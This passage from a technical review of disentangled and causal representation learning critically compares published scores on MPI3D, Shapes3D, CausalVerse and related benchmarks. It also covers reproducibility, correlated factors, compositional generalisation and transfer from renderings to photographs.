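Shapes3D scores no longer distinguish the best methods. On MPI3D-toy, flow matching has a DCI disentanglement score of 0.710 ± 0.022, compared with 0.685 ± 0.044 for EncDiff. This difference is within the spread between runs, and Chi and colleagues do not report the number of seeds. The clearest gain is on Cars3D, although every method still has a low DCI score there.

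The result also depends on the length of the code. On MPI3D-toy, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.28 with five tokens, which are too few for seven factors, to 0.65 with ten and 0.76 with 30. With ten tokens, flow matching would rank below EncDiff. Completeness fell from 0.61 with ten tokens to 0.57 with 30. Joshi and colleagues found that longer codes can inflate disentanglement scores, which may explain part of the gain in disentanglement.

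Removing the overlap penalty lowered DCI disentanglement on MPI3D-toy from 0.71 to 0.64. A simpler method of feeding in the tokens, which prevented each location from using them separately, lowered it to 0.44. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the network uses the tokens rather than from the penalty.

### Dependency sparsity

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to existing methods. It penalises the absolute partial derivatives of the generated image with respect to the code, so that each code number affects as few pixels as possible. The paper calls this dependency sparsity. The more common alternative, latent sparsity, pushes the code numbers themselves towards zero.

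Their theory allows the true factors to affect many pixels, but to recover every factor separately, it requires each one to be distinguishable from the others by which pixels it affects. In the scene with the ball and the lamp, the ball's position and hue both affect all the pixels that the ball can cover. The theorem could then separate these two factors from the others but not from each other. The same problem affects the shape, colour and size of the objects in MPI3D.

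Zheng and colleagues added the penalty to FactorVAE, DisCo and EncDiff, again without training labels, and ran three seeds on Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D. They measured the FactorVAE score and DCI for each method on each dataset, and 16 of the 18 scores improved. For example, FactorVAE's DCI score on Shapes3D rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The two declines were both for EncDiff, whose FactorVAE score on Cars3D fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and whose DCI score on MPI3D fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

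Every gain is smaller than twice its standard error. Their consistent direction is better evidence than any one result, although the two scores for each network are not independent.

The third set is probably MPI3D-toy, because EncDiff's scores on it, 0.87 and 0.68, nearly match those that Chi and colleagues report for that version. But FactorVAE scores 0.60 in one paper and 0.15 in the other, where guessing would give about 0.14. This gap is several times larger than any gain from dependency sparsity, so a large lead over an old baseline may mean only that the baseline was trained badly.

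### L-VAE on MPI3D-Complex

Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues compared six variational autoencoders on the photographs of MPI3D-Complex. The loss of such a network has two terms, the reconstruction error E and a penalty P for codes whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. A β-VAE multiplies P by a fixed number β. L-VAE learns the balance instead, by minimising

E/a + P/b + a + b,

where a and b are positive numbers that change during training. The last two terms stop a and b from growing without limit.

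For given values of E and P, this loss is smallest when a = √E and b = √P. The ratio a/b, which plays the role of β, then equals √(E/P). This ratio depends only on the sizes of the two losses and does not measure disentanglement. On MPI3D-Complex the learned ratio was 1.05, close to the value of 1 in a plain variational autoencoder (VAE).

In the table, IRS stands for interventional robustness score. ControlVAE and DynamicVAE adjust β during training to bring P to a preset value, while σ-VAE learns only the weight of E.

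| Method | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | Explicitness | IRS | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| β-VAE, β = 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| ControlVAE | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| DynamicVAE | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| σ-VAE | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| L-VAE | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

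L-VAE leads on three scores, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. Each score is a single value reported without the spread across seeds, so such small leads are not enough to conclude that L-VAE is better than the next-best methods. It is safer to conclude that all six methods separate the factors poorly, since none has a MIG above 0.16.

Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues trained the networks without labels but used labels to choose the settings. They compared 120 candidates for L-VAE and 240 for the β-VAE, then picked the batch size and number of training steps that gave the highest BetaVAE score on validation images. They also gave the latent code seven dimensions, one for each factor.

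### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

The most informative recent result comes from a much simpler method. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) trains plain autoencoders, which only compress images and rebuild them, and then applies linear independent component analysis (ICA) to the resulting codes. ICA first rescales and recombines the code numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them to make them as independent as possible.

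This can work despite the proofs that images alone do not determine the factors, because the method assumes that the mixing function, here the renderer, roughly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the factors change the image by about equal amounts. If the trained decoder also does this, the map from factors to code roughly preserves distances too, and the code can differ from the factors only by a rotation, a reflection, a shift and a small distortion. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, ICA can undo the rotation.

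Preserving distances is less restrictive here than it sounds, because an image has far more pixels than factors. The set of possible images can therefore curve through pixel space without stretching, like a sheet of paper being rolled up. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that slides across a black background. Each small step turns a strip of pixels white on one side of the square and a strip black on the other, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, larger squares change more pixels per step, but the stretching stays within limits.

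Nelson and colleagues varied only one setting, weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small and so limits how much the decoder stretches distances. The table shows InfoM, InfoE and InfoC, in that order. The scores for β-VAE and β-TCVAE are copied from Hsu and colleagues, who used the MPI3D-Complex version of MPI3D.

| Image set | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | Autoencoder and ICA |
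|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 / 0.99 / 0.16 | 0.59 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.99 / 0.52 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 / 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.66 / 0.31 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 / 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.83 / 0.33 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.70 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.82 / 0.43 |

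The autoencoder with ICA has an average InfoM of 0.65 over the four sets, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. Its codes are less compact, with an average InfoC of 0.40, compared with 0.55 for β-VAE and 0.59 for β-TCVAE. Nelson and colleagues consider compactness the least important of the three properties.

The comparison takes its other scores from a paper by Hsu and colleagues but omits the quantised autoencoder they proposed there, which favours the new method. As in that paper, labels were used to choose the settings but not to train the models.

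The result suggests that the three rendered sets are easier than the impossibility theorem implies. Each set contains every combination of factor values, so the factors are independent, as ICA requires, and smooth, noise-free rendering seems to preserve distances well enough for ICA to work. A method with a disentanglement penalty should therefore beat an autoencoder with ICA before anyone credits the penalty.

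ICA helped less on the MPI3D photographs, where it raised InfoM only from 0.42 to 0.44. One likely reason is that the theory assumes factors vary smoothly, but most factors in MPI3D-Complex have only two to four values.

InfoE rose from 0.40 to 0.66 on MPI3D, but ICA is unlikely to be the cause. ICA only recombines the code's values linearly, which a linear probe can undo, so InfoE barely changed on the other three datasets. Hsu and colleagues' plain autoencoder scored 0.72 on MPI3D-Complex, so the 0.40 probably comes from a poorly chosen autoencoder or a badly fitted probe.

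### CausalVerse: the factors are there but mixed

For causally linked factors, the broadest recent test is the one that Chen and colleagues ran on CausalVerse. They compared four methods on three of its still-image physics scenes:

- Sufficient Change uses labels for the view that each image comes from and looks for code numbers whose distribution differs between views.
- Mechanism Sparsity favours codes with few dependencies among their numbers.
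- Multiview, the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, gives two views of a scene the same code.
- Contrastive Learning also separates the codes of unrelated images.

A supervised network trained on the recorded factors serves as a reference. The table gives MCC and then R² for each method and scene, as single values with no spread across seeds.

| Method | Ball on the Slope | Cylinder Spring | Light Refraction | Average |
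|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.91 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Multiview | 0.41 / 0.97 | 0.45 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.84 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.29 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.43 / 0.97 |

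The supervised scores show that the images contain the factors and that a network can extract them. Contrastive Learning also retains almost all the information about them, with an average R² of 0.97, but its MCC is only 0.43. Mechanism Sparsity, by contrast, loses much of this information, as its low R² shows.

Rotation alone cannot explain the lowest MCC values. If a code only rotates n independent factors of equal variance, its MCC is at least 1/√n, which is 0.58 for the three factors in Light Refraction. Multiview and Contrastive Learning score 0.34 and 0.38 there. Dependence between the factors can lower this limit, but the codes may also transform the factors nonlinearly or spread each one over many dimensions.

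The R² values for this scene may be somewhat inflated. Two of its factors determine the third by Snell's law, so a flexible probe can predict all three from a code that contains only two.

None of the four methods was tested under the conditions it needs to recover single factors. Sufficient Change had too few views. Mechanism Sparsity requires sparse causal graphs, but Chen and colleagues did not make theirs sparse. Multiview and Contrastive Learning are guaranteed to recover only groups of factors, so their low MCC does not contradict their theory. These results show how the methods perform when someone applies them without checking the assumptions.

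### Videos, scene labels and training tasks

Scores were lower on video. Chen and colleagues tested five methods for sequences on Fall Simple, which shows falling objects, and on Robotics Study, which shows a robot in a room. MCC ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 and R² from 0.49 to 0.65. IDOL, which favours sparse links among the factors, had the highest MCC in both scenes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity and the use of earlier frames both help, but the evidence for earlier frames is mixed. CaRiNG, the method they credit with using earlier frames, came second in Fall Simple, but in Robotics Study it had an MCC of 0.22, lower than the 0.24 of TDRL, an older method. They attribute the lower R² in Fall Simple to its smaller objects.

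They also tested the effect of poor information about views, using the images of people in four indoor scenes. Sufficient Change scored slightly lower when trained on one scene instead of four. Wrong scene labels lowered its scores far more, giving an R² of −6.8. The probe itself must have failed badly on new images to produce a score that far below 0, so the number exaggerates how much information the code lost.

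Even the supervised network averaged an R² of only 0.65 across these tests, compared with 0.99 on the physical scenes. Factors are evidently harder to infer from a picture of a person than from a picture of a ball on a slope.

Sufficient Change scored a clearly higher MCC on Cylinder Spring when it was given the number of views its theory requires. Chen and colleagues generated a dataset for this test that is about as large as the original, so the improvement does not come from more data. This is the study's best evidence that an unmet assumption, and not just the difficulty of the images, lowers the scores.

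The training task also affects scores. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept a method's causal constraint fixed and changed only the training task. On Ball on the Slope, they used the constraint from Sufficient Change, which ties the distribution of the code to the view label. MCC was 0.48 when the network learned to reconstruct images, 0.62 with a contrastive task, and 0.38 when it learned to fill in hidden parts of the image.

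On Robotics Study, the same three tasks with TDRL's constraint gave 0.25, 0.36 and 0.08. The choice of task therefore affected the scores more than the choice among the five video methods. But a contrastive task is not enough by itself, since Contrastive Learning had an MCC of only 0.29 on Ball on the Slope in the earlier study.

The two studies report nearly the same MCC for TDRL on Robotics Study with its usual reconstruction task, 0.24 and 0.25, but R² is 0.64 in one and 0.82 in the other. R² values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the method and scene are the same.

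### Why Causal3DIdent can look easier

Results on Causal3DIdent are often more encouraging. Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* that experiments on this dataset support their identifiability theorem. Their method, CITE-VAE, separates factors that respond to an intervention from those that do not, and models how both change over time.

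Part of the contrast with CausalVerse may come from the choice of metric. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues identifies the factors that do not respond only up to an invertible linear mixture, so R² is a suitable test for them and MCC is not. A near-perfect R² on Causal3DIdent would therefore be compatible with an MCC of 0.4 on CausalVerse. Contrastive Learning gets almost exactly these two scores on CausalVerse alone.

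For d responsive factors, the theorem assumes a reference environment and 2d others that differ from it in suitable ways. It also assumes that, for each responsive factor, there is an environment in which its causes no longer influence it. Jiang and colleagues chose their controlled experiments to satisfy these assumptions, but Chen and colleagues deliberately did not ensure this in their main comparison.

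A method's assumptions can limit which of its guarantees an image set can test. The method of Benhamza and colleagues needs no interventions, but to separate individual factors it requires every type of data to have a counterpart with which it shares no factors, either directly or through a third type. An image and a caption of the same object cannot meet this condition, so a test on Multimodal3DIdent could check only the method's weaker guarantee about groups of factors.

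Finally, the images differ. Causal3DIdent shows one large object, and its causal links are loose enough that each factor varies partly on its own. In CausalVerse's physical scenes, some factors follow exactly from others, and the objects can be small. Causal3DIdent is still hard in some respects, since the encoders of von Kügelgen and colleagues largely lost the object's rotation. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running one method on both sets with the same score and supervision.

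### Repeating a published result

All these comparisons assume that other researchers can reproduce the published scores. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) tested this assumption for CausalVAE, a variational autoencoder that learns a causal graph using factor labels, in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*. They ran its public code ten times on two synthetic datasets, Pendulum and Flow Noise.

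They used two scores from the original paper, both shown here as percentages. The maximal information coefficient (MIC) measures the strength of any relationship, linear or not, between a factor and a code number. The total information coefficient (TIC) is closely related.

| Runs | Pendulum, MIC | Pendulum, TIC | Flow Noise, MIC | Flow Noise, TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 56.4 ± 1.6 |
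| All ten runs | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 56.0 ± 19.5 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 47.9 ± 25.4 |
| Without best and worst | 74.7 ± 6.9 | 60.7 ± 6.6 | 61.1 ± 22.7 | 51.4 ± 21.9 |
| Best five | 81.2 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 6.7 | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 64.6 ± 1.2 |

Even the best five runs did not reproduce the published Pendulum result. On Flow Noise, the best five runs exceeded the published figures, but the average of all ten was well below them. Training is also unstable, which the published spreads of 1 to 2 points do not reflect.

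Some runs seem to have failed almost completely. On Pendulum, the averages with and without the best and worst runs imply that those two runs' MIC scores add up to about 93. The top five runs average 81, so the best run scored at least 81 and the worst about 12 or lower.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed matched code numbers to factors in the way that gives the highest score, so the matching cannot explain the shortfall. For one β-VAE on Flow Noise, MIC ranged from 13 to 67 per cent depending on the matching.

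One conclusion of the original paper did hold in a separate comparison on Pendulum. CausalVAE had an MIC of 0.74, well above the 0.41 of a β-VAE and the 0.43 of a conditional VAE, which receives extra information as input.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed could not check CausalVAE's results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, because the public code does not cover them. They add that researchers train causal methods on different subsets of CelebA, from 20,000 images to more than 200,000, often without publishing which images they used. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed re-ran only one method, so their study does not show how common such failures are.

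### One score for everything

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also propose a single score that combines eight others: one for reconstruction, four for disentanglement and three for how realistic the generated images look. They draw each score as the length of a spoke on a wheel and compute the area of the resulting shape. This area would normally depend on the order of the spokes, so they use an "origami plot", which removes the dependence by adding a spoke of fixed length between each neighbouring pair.

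Dividing the area by its largest possible value gives the average of the eight scores. On Pendulum, this average is 0.590 for the β-VAE, 0.586 for the conditional VAE and 0.534 for CausalVAE.

Three of the eight scores have no natural range, so Sadeghi and Abd Almageed rescale them so that the best model compared gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A model's combined score therefore depends on which other models are compared. If CausalVAE is left out and the scores are rescaled for the other two models, the conditional VAE stays at 0.586, but the β-VAE drops to 0.466 and falls from first place to last.

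The choice of scores is also hard to defend. MIC and TIC measure much the same thing, so the average nearly counts it twice. None of the eight scores evaluates the learned causal graph. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed compare a good model to a car that needs all four tyres, but an average can hide a low score on one measure behind high scores on others.

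## Correlated factors and unseen combinations

Autoencoders followed by ICA did well on the rendered sets partly because those sets, unlike ordinary image collections, contain every combination of factor values. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur together in LAION-400M. Even plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or missing.

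Full crossing therefore hides the difficulties that arise when factors are correlated or when some combinations are missing from the training data. Researchers have studied both cases by leaving some images out of the usual datasets.

### Training on correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues use foot length and body height as an example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a network might store both as a single "size" number, although we can imagine a tall person with small feet.

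To create such a link, they picked two factors and drew training images with unequal probabilities. If both factors are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability is

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²).

The other factors stayed independent and uniform. The values of σ were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which for continuous factors correspond to correlations of about 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. At σ = 0.2, pairing the highest value of one factor with the lowest of the other is about 270,000 times rarer than pairing equal values.

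*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* introduced correlations between three pairs of factors in Shapes3D, one pair in dSprites and one in MPI3D. The study trained 180 models (six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with six settings and five seeds) for each of 16 conditions, or 2,880 in all. It trained another 1,380 models to test a remedy, bringing the total to 4,260.

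Correlated factors should make disentanglement harder, because these autoencoders assume that the code numbers are independent. If size and orientation were correlated in the training images but each had its own number, the decoder would often generate combinations that are rare in those images, and so would fit the data worse. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can match a correlated distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled. This puts disentangled codes at a disadvantage, whereas with independent factors they fit as well as many entangled ones.

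On Shapes3D, the trained networks behaved as the proof suggests. When object size and orientation were strongly correlated, one number in the code typically changed both together, and another changed them in opposite directions. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two factors in the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
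|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Träuble and colleagues describe the effect as substantial on all three sets, but on MPI3D the score rises by only 0.04. The networks also separated the uncorrelated factors less well on MPI3D, with a median score of about 0.15, than on Shapes3D, with 0.09, so correlation had less separation to reduce on MPI3D.

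One network trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D images learned an entangled code but could still reconstruct large objects at orientations in which it had almost never seen them. In the training images, the two entangled code numbers formed a tilted grid, and the codes of the new images extended that grid. This network had the best DCI score of its group of 180, so a typical one may do worse.

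One of the two remedies that helped uses factor labels for 100 images, about one in 5,000, to fit a linear regression from the two entangled code numbers to the two factors. This lowered the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. At σ = 0.2, where the correlation is stronger, using 10,000 labels lowered the score only to 0.15. Linear regression works less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the mixture involves more than two code numbers.

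Training on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor worked better, and often gave a perfect DCI score on Shapes3D however strong the correlation was. The pairs followed the same correlation, so if size changed, the new size was one that commonly occurred with that orientation, and the change was often small. But even from a small change in size, with everything else fixed, the network can learn which part of the code should change. Such pairs are hard to find outside a benchmark. Neighbouring video frames of a robot arm may come close, but a factor such as the length of a person's feet can't be changed between two photographs.

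### Withholding combinations and values

Correlation makes some combinations rare, and a stricter test removes them altogether. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D after removing one of the following:

- a narrow combination of all factors, such as small ellipses in the bottom right corner within a certain range of angles;
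- all images with a particular pair of values, such as squares in the right half of the picture;
- all images beyond some limit, such as any shape in the right half.

All the networks could reconstruct the narrow combination, but none could reconstruct the missing pairs or the values beyond the limit. Disentanglement affected only the kind of error. When a square on the right was missing from training, entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a shape they had seen there. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* reports that another study, which used random splits, also found that disentanglement in such autoencoders did not help with new combinations.

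Montero and colleagues then replaced the learned code with the true factor values and trained only a decoder, which failed on the same images. If no training image shows "square" and "right" together, the training loss does not constrain what the decoder draws for that combination, so even a perfect code does not guarantee a correct image.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how well models predict the factors in unfamiliar images, a different task from generating such images. They tested 17 methods and more than 2,000 models. Each model trained on about 30 per cent of an image set and had to predict the factors in the rest. Besides a random split, they used a composition split (new combinations of familiar values), an interpolation split (unseen values between familiar ones) and an extrapolation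 split (unseen values at the end of the range).

The table gives R² on MPI3D-real for seven of the methods. The first three learn a code without factor labels, and a small network then learns to predict the factors from it. Two of these, SlowVAE and PCL, train on pairs of similar images. The other four are image networks trained directly on the labels. The last one was first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs.

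| Method | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| SlowVAE | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| PCL | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Plain convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

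The composition column is the most informative, although its name is misleading for MPI3D. The training images included all combinations of colour and shape, but the test images showed the arm in new poses. At least one joint was in the first six of its 40 positions in every training image, while both joints were beyond the first six in every test image.

The other two columns include a task that no network could do, because on MPI3D Schott and colleagues withheld an object colour and a background colour from training. They had meant to withhold values only of factors with a natural order. The data file numbers colours arbitrarily, so an encoder cannot work out the number of a colour it has never seen.

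When only one factor was outside the training range, the networks still predicted the others fairly well, but their predictions for that factor shifted towards the training average. For example, if the arm turned further than in any training image, a network would usually predict an angle from the training set.

Disentangled codes did no better than direct training on labels, and mostly did worse. Among the codes, though, DCI disentanglement had a correlation of 0.63 with test R². When Schott and colleagues gave the small prediction network the true factor values as input, R² was at least 0.99 on every split. The network only had to copy its input, which limits what this result shows, but it does locate the problem in the encoders. The encoders' codes stop matching the factors outside the training range, where identifiability theorems give no guarantee.

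Scores on the composition split also depend on the image set. On Shapes3D, all but one of the 17 methods scored above 0.9, probably because the floor, wall and object are always in the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. On MPI3D, a network first has to locate the arm.

### More combinations or more images

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a later paper by Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), explains why results of this kind vary so much. It grades a test's difficulty by how many factor values a withheld image shares with the closest training image. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour. If the training set lacks only small blue cubes, every pair of those values still appears in it, so a small blue cube shares two values with the closest training image. If the training set also lacks all other small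 cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, a small blue cube shares only one.

Researchers trained more than 5,000 models on labelled images from six datasets, including MPI3D. Accuracy usually fell as the withheld images became less similar to the training images, and no model could handle factor values that were entirely missing from training. They also designed a network that treats the factors more separately, which was 23 per cent more accurate than the baselines and needed 16 per cent more parameters. Giving each factor its own subnetwork took 600 per cent more. Building separation into a network can evidently help, although a high disentanglement score does not guarantee good results.

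Training on more values and combinations improves accuracy on unseen combinations much more than adding images of familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise two factors with three values each. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on familiar ones. When they used more values and included over three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the remainder exceeded 90 per cent on most sets. They selected the best version of each network by its test score, which favours high accuracy, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training data for networks that generate images.

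The successful networks had roughly additive codes, in which the code for a red cube is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "cube". With such a code, three combinations are enough to work out a fourth:

code(blue ball) = code(blue cube) + code(red ball) − code(red cube).

Large pretrained models have partly additive codes. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) examined the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of rendered animals. They trained linear classifiers on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. Sums of one vector per factor value explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant part of the codes, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for an untrained network. Models with more additive codes were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

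A proof for two-valued factors and idealised training shows that linear classifiers can generalise reliably only if the code is additive and different factors change it in perpendicular directions. The pretrained models come fairly close to meeting the perpendicularity condition. However, the evidence that additivity itself improves accuracy is correlational, and a better model might score higher on both for some other reason.

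These conditions do not require one code number per factor. The 45-degree rotation of the ball's position and the lamp's hue satisfies both conditions, because each factor still adds its own contribution in its own direction, but its DCI disentanglement is 0. A code can therefore handle new combinations well and still have a low disentanglement score. This may be one reason why *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear.

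### Reading a factor and changing it

People also want disentangled codes so that they can change one property without changing the others. A high disentanglement score does not show that this will work, because most scores only measure how the numbers in the code vary with the factors.

The clearest test so far uses text. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences with four recorded concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often positive sentiment occurred together with science. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained sparse autoencoders to re-express the models' internal activity as a long list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero at once.

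The features scored well on DCI's disentanglement and informativeness measures, since most reflected a single concept and simple probes could recover all four concepts. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", set it to five times its highest normal level, and measured the effect with probes on the model's last layer. The intended value usually became more likely, but the probabilities of other concepts' values also changed. Selectivity, the change in the target divided by the summed changes in the values of other concepts, averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 depending on the model and autoencoder. Each target had seven to nine of these other values, so at 0.25 a typical one changed about half as much as the target.

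Each feature had side effects of its own, which did not come from interactions between features. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Some of the side effects may be due to pushing features so far beyond their normal range, and the probes measured the model's internal state rather than the text it would write. Still, the study is good evidence that high DCI disentanglement does not ensure separate control.

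Montero and colleagues ran a related test on dSprites. They gave their network two images and an instruction. If the instruction was "shape", for example, the network had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table shows the reconstruction loss, where lower is better.

| Removed from training | Disentanglement | Loss, training | Loss, withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
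| A pair of values | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Values beyond a limit | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The network learned to change one factor at a time among combinations seen in training, and its code became highly disentangled. This control failed on the larger gaps in the training combinations. Tests that change one number in the code and measure the factors in the decoded picture should therefore include combinations missing from training.

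### Building harder tests from a crossed set

Full crossing makes the default test easy, but it also makes these harder tests possible. A researcher who withholds the green croissants in MPI3D-Complex from training still has photographs of them to test on. With web images, a combination missing from training is often missing from the test images too.

To correlate colour with shape, a researcher could give each of the four shapes a usual colour, then keep all 28,800 photographs of each usual pairing and a tenth of those of the other 12 pairings. This gives 4 × 28,800 + 12 × 2,880 = 149,760 training images, in which the shape predicts the colour 77 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the full dataset. The remaining 311,040 photographs, all of unusual pairings, can serve as the test set. Training a second network on 149,760 randomly chosen images would show how much of any drop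 in performance comes from having fewer images.

A researcher can sample images with chosen probabilities to give the recorded factors any joint distribution over their existing values, including one that follows a causal graph. But sampling cannot add effects that the makers never photographed. For example, a real croissant changes colour and texture together as it bakes, and no subset of MPI3D-Complex can show this change.

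## Whether results carry over to cameras and physical apparatus

A renderer produces exactly the same image whenever it receives the same factor values, but photographs of the same scene vary because lamps flicker and sensors add noise. Researchers who work with renderings may still hope to transfer the trained encoder, or just the choice of method and settings, to photographs. In the 2019 MPI3D study, the choice of method and settings transferred much better than the encoder. A later experiment with coloured light and polarisers tested whether causal methods work at all when trained directly on photographs.

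### Encoders and settings in the MPI3D study

For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues used their photographs (MPI3D-real), realistic renderings and toy renderings, which all show the same combinations of factors. On each set, they trained the six kinds of variational autoencoder from the study by Locatello and colleagues, with five settings and three seeds:

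6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 270 models.

The photographs were the hardest to reconstruct and the toy renderings were the easiest, but the methods' relative performance was similar on all three sets.

Gondal and colleagues tested direct transfer by running photographs through encoders trained only on renderings. MIG was clearly lower than for encoders trained on photographs, and other disentanglement scores showed the same pattern. Scores varied so much between settings and seeds that the study cannot show which method transfers best.

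A FactorVAE trained on toy renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all. One trained on realistic renderings almost always reproduced the background colour, the camera height and the arm's pose correctly, but it often drew a different object. Realism therefore helped with the factors that change many pixels but did little for the object, which covers few.

Gondal and colleagues then tested whether renderings can at least help a researcher choose a method and its settings:

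1. Pick a disentanglement score at random, and find the combination of method and setting that does best on the renderings by that score.
2. Take a model trained on photographs with that combination.
3. Compare it with a randomly chosen model trained on photographs, using a random score and seed.

The chosen model won 72 per cent of the time when the choice came from realistic renderings and 78 per cent when it came from toy renderings, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the renderings were no help. This is useful because only the renderings need factor labels, which the renderer supplies automatically.

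Both figures are well above the 55 per cent that Locatello and colleagues found when they transferred settings to a different image set and a different score. The three MPI3D sets share their factors, objects and camera positions, which probably explains much of the difference.

The 78 per cent is surprising because toy renderings look much less like photographs than realistic ones do, and encoders trained on them transferred worse. One possible explanation is that an encoder has to handle the shading and texture of the photographs, while a good setting may depend more on how many factors there are and how much of the image each one changes. Those are nearly the same in toy and realistic renderings.

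However, the experiment is too small to show that crude renderings are the better guide. Each score is used to pick one of only 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of method and setting, and with about six scores, each percentage is an average over about six picks. A single different pick that beat 86 per cent of its rivals instead of 50 would raise that average by the observed 6 points. Gondal and colleagues give no error bars. The results better support the conclusion that both kinds of rendering beat guessing, which is also consistent with the high rank correlations they found between models' scores on different sets.

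### Later transfer experiments

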